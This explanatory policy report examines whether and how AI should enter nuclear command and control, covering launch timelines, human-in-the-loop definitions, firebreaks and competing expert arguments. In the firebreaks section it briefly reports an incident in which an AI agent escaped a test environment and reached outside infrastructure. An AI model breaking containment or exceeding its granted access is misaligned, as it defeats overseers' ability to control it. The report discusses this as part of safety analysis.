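# Keeping nuclear launch decisions with human leaders: procedures, training and better warning as alternatives to AI

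## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack, support its leader's decision and carry orders to its forces. Some analysts count 250 separate systems in the American NC3, on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and much of the equipment dates from the Cold War. The Department of Defense is replacing many of these systems and has to decide how much artificial intelligence (AI) the new ones should contain.

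Military commanders hope that AI will sort warning data faster and give leaders a clearer picture. Critics answer that a leader with a few minutes to decide cannot check what a model has produced. Some of them would rather put the effort into measures that need no AI, such as rules that require two people to act together, longer deadlines, training for leaders, better sensors, and stronger cyber defence. Judging any of these proposals requires knowing what happens, and how fast, between the first sign of a missile and a retaliatory launch.

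Most public information about how a nuclear launch is ordered concerns the United States, and other states' procedures differ. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes India and Pakistan as having more centralised systems under collective bodies led by their prime ministers, with few command hubs, close to the political centre. China's system is simpler than the American one and has less old hardware.

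### The launch sequence

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for one case, in which Russia fires missiles at the United States and the United States launches its own before the Russian warheads arrive. Strategists call this launch under attack. The minutes below are estimates by Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who later became a scholar of nuclear command, and are not official figures.

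| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning officers report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and dial advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
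| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates and chooses |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

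The satellites send their data directly to warning teams at several command posts. Two of these teams must make the first report. One is at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and the other is at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces. They report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

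The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides the work of assessing an attack into four steps. Sensors detect and report an event (surveillance). Analysts combine the reports with one another and with other intelligence (correlation). Officers talk to the sensor sites to check what the automated displays show (warning). Finally, the NORAD commander judges whether an attack on North America is in progress (assessment).

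American practice is to seek confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, but public accounts differ on when that confirmation comes. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only after two independent sensors have detected the threat. On Blair's timetable, the first call rests on satellite data, and the president hears of the attack and the options for answering it before the ground radars have detected anything. The radars confirm the attack while the president is already deliberating. The Department of Defense writes only that two sources help make the assessment as credible as possible, which fits either account.

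The conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress on launch authority. But Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that key advisers often failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real alerts over missile activity by North Korea and others. Sometimes none did, which left the president alone on the line with the head of STRATCOM. Advisers who do join listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

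The president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a satchel containing a book of prepared war plans. The president picks one of these plans or, if time allows, asks STRATCOM to draw up another. The president then reads identifying codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to officers in the Pentagon's war room. These officers have followed the conference from the start and begin to prepare the order before the president announces a choice.

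The order is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to strike, the codes that unlock the weapons, and a code that the crews check against one in their own safes. It goes directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews at the same time as the rest of the chain of command, so it doesn't pass through any senior officer between the war room and the crews. The crews of the Minuteman missiles, which are based in silos on land, can finish their checklist in a little over a minute. STRATCOM's main task by then is to relay the order. Blair knew of an exercise in which it relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

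Estimates of how long the president would have to think vary. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes, but in the 2018 article Blair put it at six or less in some situations, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. All of them assume that missiles from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, but they differ in how much time they subtract for confirming that the attack is real and launching U.S. missiles.

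The last of those subtractions can be checked against a declassified 1975 report by RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military (National Security Archive, 2019). According to the report, Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. On Blair's timetable that would be minute 24, when missiles are already leaving their silos, so the two estimates roughly agree. It is much harder for outsiders to estimate how long assessment and briefing take, because so much of the process remains secret.

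The timetable also describes an extreme case. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, when by Blair's reckoning the president would still be deliberating, but most other cases would unfold more slowly. The pressure to use the missiles or lose them arises only when a massive attack is heading for the nuclear forces, not when a lone missile is, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong* (2025) points out about a film with that plot. American submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later. A president considering the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war that was going badly would not face a thirty-minute deadline.

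### Five functions, and a possible use of AI in each

The launch sequence is the best-known part of NC3, but the system operates every day. The Department of Defense divides NC3's work into five functions: situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, force direction and force management. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, defines each of them.

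*Situation monitoring* means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. It takes up most of the first fifteen minutes of Blair's timetable, and the most concrete proposals for AI are mostly for this stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other tools could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or flag unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. In September, Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was also seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. Agahi cautions that a model may lack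 the political and military context needed to decide whether a detected launch is a genuine threat.

*Decision-making* covers assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons. Command centres already have software that shows leaders their options and the consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI versions to also recommend courses of action within moments, with humans still making the final decision.

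*Planning* means drafting and revising plans for using the weapons. Most of it happens long before a crisis, which is why the football can contain a book of prepared options. Planners have traditionally worked with fixed flight profiles and logistics. An AI tool could instead generate strike options continuously and re-rank them as intelligence comes in.

*Force direction* means carrying out decisions, including decisions to stop a strike or disable weapons. The proposal here is for AI to help choose the route an order takes. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* covered a 2025 symposium panel where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3. One general argued that signals will travel in a hundred directions, that some of the paths may be compromised, and that a human operator will not be able to tell which path is safest. The general concluded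 that "AI has to be part of that."

*Force management* covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of the forces. An AI model can use data on past equipment failures to predict the next one, so that technicians replace a part before it breaks. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists this predictive maintenance among the supporting jobs that AI already does.

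These uses carry very different risks. A technician has days to notice an error in a maintenance model, but an error in a warning model reaches a president who may have seven minutes, or only two, to decide.

AI can also influence a launch decision from outside NC3. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. Leaders may not know that a model shaped what they are reading. A 2026 incident suggests how this might happen, although it involved no nuclear forces. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts CNN's reporting that the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were in the air before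 anyone found the mistake. A ban on AI inside NC3 would not have covered the analyst's software.

### Automation, machine learning and language models

People use the word AI for quite different kinds of software, and they fail in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions written by a programmer. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can test the program in advance and trace how it reached a result. NC3 has relied on such programs for decades. When a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, the warning system generates an alert by itself. Other programs track the readiness of the forces, calculate where incoming missiles will land, and compose the coded launch message after a person decides to launch.

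A narrow machine learning model does one job, using rules it derives from examples rather than rules written by programmers. Mishra and Reiner cite NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be in separate systems. Such models can find patterns that no programmer thought of, but they do not understand the wider situation and often need retraining when conditions change. Training them for nuclear warning is awkward because no state has ever fired nuclear-armed missiles at another. The examples have to come from tests, space launches, conventional missile attacks and simulations.

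Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and can do almost any task that involves words, such as summarising reports, comparing options or drafting a recommendation. Developers also build them into agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2025, Shanahan considered the models of the day too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Shanahan also considered them a more immediate risk than their distance from the nuclear forces would suggest, because analysts elsewhere in government were already trying them out.

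Some contradictions in the literature arise because writers use the term "AI" loosely. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, while Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI, which explains part of the disagreement.

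### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed until a person acts. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2012 Department of Defense definition under which a human operator must select the weapon's specific targets and authorise the attack. The Washington Times (2024) gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket and predicts its path before a person decides whether to fire an interceptor.

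A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and a person can step in only to stop it. Some US Navy ships carry defences that detect, track and fire at incoming anti-ship missiles this way. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The labels fit single steps better than whole systems. In Blair's sequence, a satellite reports heat automatically, warning officers must then state their confidence before the call goes to the president, and no missile is launched until the president has chosen. A government could hand the officers' step to a model and still say truthfully that a human decides on launch. Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, as commander of NORAD, told a Senate committee that the military had to get away from "human in the loop", and FedScoop reported that he wanted to automate the detection of threats and move people further out of the loop.

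Official American policy is stricter on paper. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and informing surely includes warning. The officers on the 2025 panel asked for slightly less, which TWZ described as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop".

### Two opposed demands

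Whatever the mix of people and machines, NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Saltini and colleagues call this the always-never dilemma. They list positive controls, which help ensure that the weapons work when ordered, such as hardened communications, mobile command posts and bombers on alert. Negative controls, which help prevent any other use, include locks on the weapons, storing warheads apart from their missiles, and requiring two people to act together.

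Safeguards against an unauthorised launch can also make it harder to carry out a legitimate order. According to Blair, only the Pentagon war room and the alternate command centres hold the unlock codes, so a rogue American launch crew cannot start a war by itself. But an enemy who destroyed those centres could leave the United States with working missiles, loyal crews and no one able to release the weapons. The military guards against this with backups, including a flying command post ready to take off within minutes.

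During the Cold War, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan went further and gave military commanders extensive authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement known as predelegation. This made retaliation more certain, since killing the president would no longer have prevented it. It also let unelected officers decide whether to use the weapons, and the government cut the practice back when the Cold War ended.

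## The case for investing in people, procedures and warning instead of AI

Some arms control analysts and former officials think that nuclear-armed states would gain more safety from better procedures, better-prepared leaders and better sensors than from AI. Their case has five premises. Nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train or test a model. A leader who formally makes the decision may still depend on an assessment shaped by a model. Delay is often useful because it leaves time for checking and diplomacy. The known weaknesses of nuclear command, control and communications have known remedies that do not need AI. Money and attention that go to AI do not go to those remedies.

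### How far the critics go

Few of these critics reject every use of AI. The strictest, Getto (2026), argues in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the military should keep AI "entirely out" of nuclear command and control, although it will continue to use AI elsewhere.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed that AI used for early warning stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Kimball also proposed that the military not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war.

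Shanahan writes that the goal is "not to halt AI adoption" and expects AI to be very useful for designing warheads and keeping them safe. Shanahan mainly wants governments to trace how AI in ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and information networks could influence a nuclear decision, and wants analysts to be required to disclose when they use generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. If the studies show that the combined effects of some use are too dangerous, Shanahan would consider prohibiting it.

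AI is already entering nuclear work. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organization, calls for independent reviews in every nuclear-armed state to look for ways that someone could use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, but Williams thinks this may no longer hold once AI is involved.

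Agahi's view is closest to that of AI's supporters. Agahi expects AI to be useful in early warning, as long as the models are reliable and support human judgement without replacing it.

For most of these writers, the dispute is about priorities and who bears the burden of proof. Shanahan considers nuclear operations perhaps the best case for the precautionary principle, the rule that people who propose a change with possibly catastrophic results must first show that it is safe. An error in one model could spread through connected systems, and testers cannot rule out such an error because no simulation captures all of NC3 in a real crisis.

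The present system could also cause a catastrophe. Kimball concedes that the world is already exposed to irrational behaviour by the few people who can order a launch. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk of one under today's semi-automated assessment. But Long's essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives no figures for either risk, and under the precautionary principle that uncertainty counts against using AI.

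### No nuclear war to learn from

In an early 2025 debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* covered, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policies on autonomy in weapons, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Self-driving cars have plenty of data from real roads, he said, and they have still driven into parked fire trucks. He worried more about a warning model that works well for years in peacetime, so that its operators learn to trust it, and then fails in the first real crisis because that crisis is unlike anything in its data.

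Shanahan makes a similar point about language models. States have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice and seriously considered using them in relatively few crises. Developers can add war games, simulations and decades of writing on deterrence to the training data, but most of that material records what people imagined they would do.

Long answers that early warning does have data. American satellites and radars have recorded many missile launches, and a missile's exhaust looks the same whatever the missile carries. A model can therefore learn to recognise a launch, although it may not learn from records of tests what hundreds of missiles at once would look like, or how an enemy's jamming would affect the sensors. Judging whether a launch is an attack also requires knowing what the other government intends, and there are few past examples to learn that from. So the missing data matter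 much less for detecting missiles than for interpreting an opponent or recommending a response.

Scharre also said that AI is "terrible at adapting to novelty." That argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, because language models have become much better at problems unlike those in their training data. But better models are still hard to test. To be 95 percent confident that a model will misjudge fewer than one nuclear crisis in a hundred, a military would need to see it handle about 300 independent crises without error, by a standard statistical rule. The military could simulate that many crises, but the results would measure only the model's performance in simulations.

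The same arithmetic applies to people. Nobody has shown that presidents and warning officers would misjudge fewer than one crisis in a hundred, and the record of false alarms is not reassuring. But people have a record in real crises, and models have none. Researchers can test how well a model detects missiles by using recorded launches, but no experiment can establish how well it would read an opponent's intentions in a nuclear war.

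### Deciding on a model's account of events

Almost every government that has addressed the matter promises that a human will decide whether to launch. Critics accept this promise but doubt that it is enough. Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders rely on assessments generated by AI, or if AI leaves them so little time that they have no alternative. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" would mean for a president who "is being informed only by screens driven by GPT".

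This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. A model sorts the sensor data and discards what it classes as noise. An analyst summarises what remains, a commander reports high confidence, and the president hears a one-minute briefing. A person acts at every step after the first, but none of them has seen the data the model discarded. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes the same problem at the other end of the process, where software could give the president a menu of strikes that may leave out creative solutions a person would have thought of.

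AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the worry on political grounds, arguing that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement on the most important decision of their life. That is plausible for advice, but a leader's judgement depends on what they believe is happening, and a president who would never ask a model whether to retaliate might still believe a report that two hundred missiles are on their way.

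A better objection is that leaders have always depended on summaries. Presidents already choose from a binder of plans that others wrote, and warning officers work from automated displays. But AI could make the source of a summary harder to question. A president can ask the NORAD commander why confidence is high, and the commander's staff can call the radar site. If the answer is that a model rated the data that way, the questioning may stop there. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a minimum: decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The last condition would be hard to meet in the seven minutes Blair's timetable allows.

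Critics also point to conventional war. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI to help identify targets much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi treats the strike as an example of what happens when a military relies on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, while Getto says only that it may be one. The strike is a reason to worry about hurried targeting, but it is weak evidence about nuclear warning, which involves different staff, data and procedures.

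Researchers can test this premise much more directly than the one about missing data, because experiments can measure how often people accept a machine's wrong answer or reject a correct one. Shanahan is "equally wary" of people who reject a correct answer and follow their instincts, and thinks this could be just as disastrous in a nuclear crisis.

### The value of delay

At a February 2026 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists, one panellist argued that responding slowly to a nuclear escalation can itself calm things down. Military organisations usually treat speed as an advantage, but governments that communicate through diplomats and other human channels move more slowly and with more restraint, and have time to notice a mistake. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could remove this protection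 by speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information.

Supporters of AI answer that they want to give leaders more time. In the debate with Scharre, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that time spent working out what is happening leaves less time for the decision, so faster analysis would "expand the decision space". In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) accepts this goal but fears that states will use the time saved to respond faster.

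Blair's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Warning officers have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report, so faster analysis at that stage could save three minutes at most. Reaching the president and dialling advisers into a conference takes much of the next five minutes, and a better model of missile tracks would not speed that up. Software also cannot make the ground radars detect the missiles before they come into view, so if the first call came earlier, the president would spend longer deliberating on satellite data alone. Three more minutes would be a large gain for someone who has only seven, but a government that gave up launching before impact would remove the deadline altogether.

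A state that waits may lose its silos and command posts, and an enemy who expects it to wait may be more tempted to strike first. An adversary's AI could make waiting even riskier. Shanahan warns that AI good enough to find submarines and mobile missile launchers could undermine a state's confidence that it can retaliate after an attack. A government cannot prevent this by keeping AI out of its own NC3.

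The critics have good reason to doubt that the military will use any time AI saves for deliberation. In 2025 the head of STRATCOM told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". A military could settle the matter by timing exercises with and without AI and publishing how long the leader had to decide in each.

### Remedies that already exist, and what AI might displace

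Governments have decades of experience with ways to make a nuclear crisis slower and less ambiguous. The European Leadership Network lists several. Hotlines let leaders ask each other what is going on. Notice of missile tests and large exercises reduces the risk that someone will mistake them for an attack. Regular contact between militaries builds familiarity before a crisis. De-alerting, or keeping weapons at lower readiness so they take longer to launch, reduces the pressure to act on a warning. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July, also calls on states to lower alert levels and move away from launching on warning.

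These measures are already known and don't need a machine-learned model, but they can be hard to carry out. A hotline works only if the other side is willing to answer, and a state may refuse to take its nuclear forces off high alert unless its rival does the same and can prove it. The last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Measures that a government can take alone, such as reviewing its safeguards or training its leaders, face fewer obstacles.

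The older remedies cannot replace AI in every job. According to Long, satellites now produce more images than human analysts can look at, so the American agency that processes them already uses machine learning for the first pass. Long suggests this may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, goes further and argues that strategists who do without AI in their analysis also take a risk, because they work from narrower evidence. Investigators can compare the two approaches by asking whether a procedure, a better sensor or a model would have caught each past false alarm.

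The argument about opportunity cost is the least well supported of the five. It is plausible, since the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 and the head of STRATCOM told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. But neither Shanahan nor Kimball names a safeguard that lost its funding to an AI project. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, which suggests that there may be little nuclear AI money to redirect. Many of the proposed remedies, such as testing a hotline or giving notice of an exercise, also cost little, so governments that neglect them probably do so more from lack of will than from lack of money.

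The argument is more convincing about expertise. Williams observes that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The few who understand both would have to test every new AI tool, which would leave them less time for existing safeguards. It is much harder to find out how senior officials and scarce experts divide their time than how money is spent, which budgets can show.

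### Firebreaks

Even critics who accept AI in low-risk jobs worry that it will gradually spread to riskier ones, a process called function creep. Long, who is fairly relaxed about AI, describes how this might happen. The president's binder of nuclear options is on paper. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then have the software suggest information that the president seems to be looking for, and finally have it recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. The president could end up with an AI adviser without anyone having decided to provide one. Long considers each step "potentially reasonable", but thinks that each probably adds risk.

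In NC3, a firebreak is a barrier that keeps a tool approved for one function from being used for a more sensitive one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an administrative firebreak, under which a support tool would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation before taking on a riskier function. The president's tablet, for example, would need separate approval before it began to make recommendations.

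Kimball also wants automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human has approved it, and wants warning software to have no physical connection to launch authority. The European Leadership Network proposes several layers of barriers to keep an AI tool from reaching data or functions outside its role. It cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. The network argues that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, though it does not claim that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

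A physical firebreak can stop a warning model from launching a missile, but it cannot stop the model's mistake from reaching the president in a briefing, which is the danger that most concerns Shanahan and Williams. Firebreaks are also harder to build around language models. A model that predicts when a pump will fail can do nothing else, so officials can approve it for that job and be fairly sure it won't be used for another. A language model approved for summarising reports can also recommend a response if an officer asks for one. A firebreak would have to control what people ask the model and what they do with its answers, as well as where it runs.

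Nobody has yet worked out these alternatives in detail. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, describes existing recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draw up a list of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the American system, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there.

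## The case for AI in supporting roles with humans deciding

Most people who want AI in NC3 agree with its critics that a human must decide whether to launch. The two sides disagree about the work before and after that decision. Supporters think that people do some of this work too slowly or never get to it, and that software could help without taking over.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has made this case most prominently. Gen. Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, discussed it in two 2024 talks reported by TWZ. He said that when a president asks how the military could carry out an idea, STRATCOM may need a couple of hours to answer, and that it would be better to come back with options in a couple of minutes. He also wanted software to track the status of the forces and save terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor". He said STRATCOM had no equivalent of the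 computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and never would.

On Blair's timetable, a president under attack has no time to wait for a new plan and must pick one from the book. If STRATCOM could draw up a plan in two minutes, the president could ask for a new one even during an attack. That would give the president more choice, but staff would have almost no time to check the new plan, while they have months to check the plans in the book.

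The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports using AI to help predict what an enemy will do. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a model built from profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims, their forces and how much they have at stake. A planner could ask it what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. In Peters's invented example, the model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they can predict these reactions better than people can.

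Austin Long, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is more cautious than either. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Long goes through the functions of NC3 and considers which of them would benefit from AI at little risk.

### Long's ranking of uses

Long compares each use with how the military does the job today. The ranking has no numbers, so the order in the middle of this table is approximate.

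| Use of AI | Long's placing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, logistics and routine updates | Low risk | The work resembles civilian jobs that suit AI |
| Routing orders to the forces | Low risk | AI could restore connections after an attack |
| Planning | Probably less risky | Analysts already use machine learning on the images behind targeting |
| Early warning | Modest risk compared with today | Warning is already highly automated, and past launches provide data |
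| Aids for the president's decision | Risk probably rises with each step | Researchers are only starting to understand how advanced AI affects human judgement |
| Reassigning weapons during an attack | High risk | Software would redesign a nuclear attack as it unfolded |
| Deciding to launch without a human | Extreme risk | Nobody knows whether software could reproduce a leader's judgement |

*Maintenance and logistics* come first because moving spare parts between distant bases is much the same job whether or not the parts are for nuclear forces. Long suggests that AI might also help prevent mistakes like those of 2007, when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country. But ground crews had skipped required checks that would have caught the error, so the example doesn't show a need for AI.

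Long also includes software agents that update cryptographic keys, which seems riskier than predicting when a pump will fail. An agent that sent the wrong keys to many units at once might leave them unable to verify a legitimate order, and a technician might not notice the error until someone tried to send an order.

*Routing orders* ranks low for a better reason. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the 2025 panel that no human operator could pick the safest path for a message. He also said that a human must stay in the loop because corrupted data would mislead the AI. These statements seem to conflict, since a person who can't judge the path can't check the software's choice, but missile crews can still check the code in the order itself, whatever route it took. A routing error could therefore delay or lose a real order, but it could not by itself create a false order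 with a valid code.

*Planning* covers two jobs. One is studying satellite images to find and describe targets. Machine learning is already used for this and, according to Long, has not produced risky results so far. The other is adaptive planning, which means going beyond the prepared plans to create new options during a crisis. Cotton wanted to speed this up. Long thinks AI could help, for instance with bomber routes, but warns that a rapid supply of new options could cause problems for the person who has to choose among them.

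*Reassigning weapons* shows how a useful tool can become dangerous. If a missile fails as it leaves its silo, software could look for another that can reach the same target, work out whether using it would leave some other target uncovered, and judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. Long sees a benefit in this, because a state that wasted fewer weapons might be able to deploy fewer. But if the software can also make the change by itself, it alters an attack the president has already approved, when people have almost no time to notice a mistake. Long places this among the riskier uses even if the software needs prior authorisation.

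The most automated option is software that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Long thinks it might appeal to a leader who fears being killed and trusts no successor. The Soviet Union built a comparable, semi-automated launch system called Perimetr.

Long's ranking compares the risk of AI uses with that of today's practice, but it does not compare AI with other measures, such as a better sensor or a stricter checklist. This is a serious limitation for a government choosing between them, because a low-risk use of AI can still be the worse choice.

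### From a paper handbook to an adviser

Long describes small steps from the president's binder, known as the Black Book, to an AI adviser. The point at which the leader's role changes seems to depend on who selects the information that the president sees.

Putting the same pages on a tablet would change very little. Staff would still have chosen the contents in advance, and the added dangers, such as a flat battery or an altered file, are familiar. Three-dimensional displays would change slightly more. They would show the same facts, but a designer would have decided which ones to make vivid, and a moving picture of destroyed missile silos may affect a president more than a line of text estimating how many people would die.

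The next step is to link the pages to databases that the president can search. A president can already ask for any information, so Long wonders whether getting it faster and without a staff officer would make a difference. It might, because an officer who hears a question can point out a misunderstanding behind it or fetch someone who knows more, while a search tool would only return results. The president would still decide what to ask.

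That changes when the software starts to predict what the president wants to know. If a president looks up how many missiles are approaching and how many American silos would survive, the software might infer that the president is thinking about retaliation and bring up strike plans. A warning that the radars had not yet confirmed the attack might have been more useful, but the president would have no way of knowing what the software had left out. People also select what goes into the Black Book, but they do it long before a crisis, and colleagues can review their choices. Nobody could review a selection that software made in seconds for a president with seven minutes to decide.

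In Long's last step, the software recommends courses of action and lists their pros and cons. In one way this is easier to handle than the guessing, even though it looks like the biggest change. The president knows it is a recommendation, and may hear a different one from the head of STRATCOM on the same call.

Long imagines basing these recommendations on "objective parameters" that officials define beforehand. Officials would still have to decide, for example, how many civilian deaths to accept to destroy one more enemy missile. That is a moral judgement, and building it into the software means staff make part of it before the president hears anything about the crisis. A language model would raise a different problem, because it does not apply a fixed scoring rule that officials could inspect. Companies are already adopting this kind of tool. Mishra and Reiner describe teams of AI agents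 that generate scenarios and recommendations for business executives.

Forecasts can also influence a decision. In Peters's example, the chances of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii add up to 12 percent. An officer could tell the president that there is a 12 percent chance of a nuclear attack on American territory, or an 88 percent chance of none. Both statements are accurate, but they might lead to different decisions.

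The percentages would also look more reliable than they could be, because there are no past nuclear wars to check them against. The military could test such a model on ordinary events, such as China's reactions to sanctions or naval patrols, but good results there would not show that it could predict the use of nuclear weapons.

Human advisers have no record of predicting nuclear retaliation either, so Peters is right to ask for a comparison. But an adviser who says "I think they would back down" is plainly guessing, while a figure of 68 percent looks like a measurement. Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. If a model of China's leaders had the same tendency, it would exaggerate the danger of a nuclear response. That would make some commanders more careful, but others might conclude they should strike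 first.

### How much risk an AI false alarm would add

Long's most optimistic claim about a sensitive function is that the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. A model could add a comparison with records of past launches and quickly take in other intelligence, such as how ready an enemy's nuclear forces are or where its submarines are patrolling.

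Launch records and readiness reports would affect false alarms differently. Records of past launches help a model recognise a missile, while readiness reports help it estimate how likely an attack is before any sensor has detected one. That estimate matters a great deal when a signal is ambiguous. Suppose a sensor reading is a thousand times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If the model starts from a one-in-a-billion chance of an attack on a quiet day, the reading raises that chance to only about one in a million. If it starts from one in a thousand during a crisis, the same reading raises it to about 50 percent.

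These numbers are invented, and the reasoning is sound if the starting estimates are right. But the example shows how such a model could do very well in peacetime and produce most of its false alarms during crises, when leaders are most likely to believe them, and how an average false alarm rate would hide this.

The effect also depends on how engineers connect the model to the existing system. If both must indicate an attack before an alert goes out, the model cannot add false alarms, but it might block a genuine warning. If either can raise an alert alone, the model adds a false alarm whenever it wrongly raises an alert that the existing system would not have raised.

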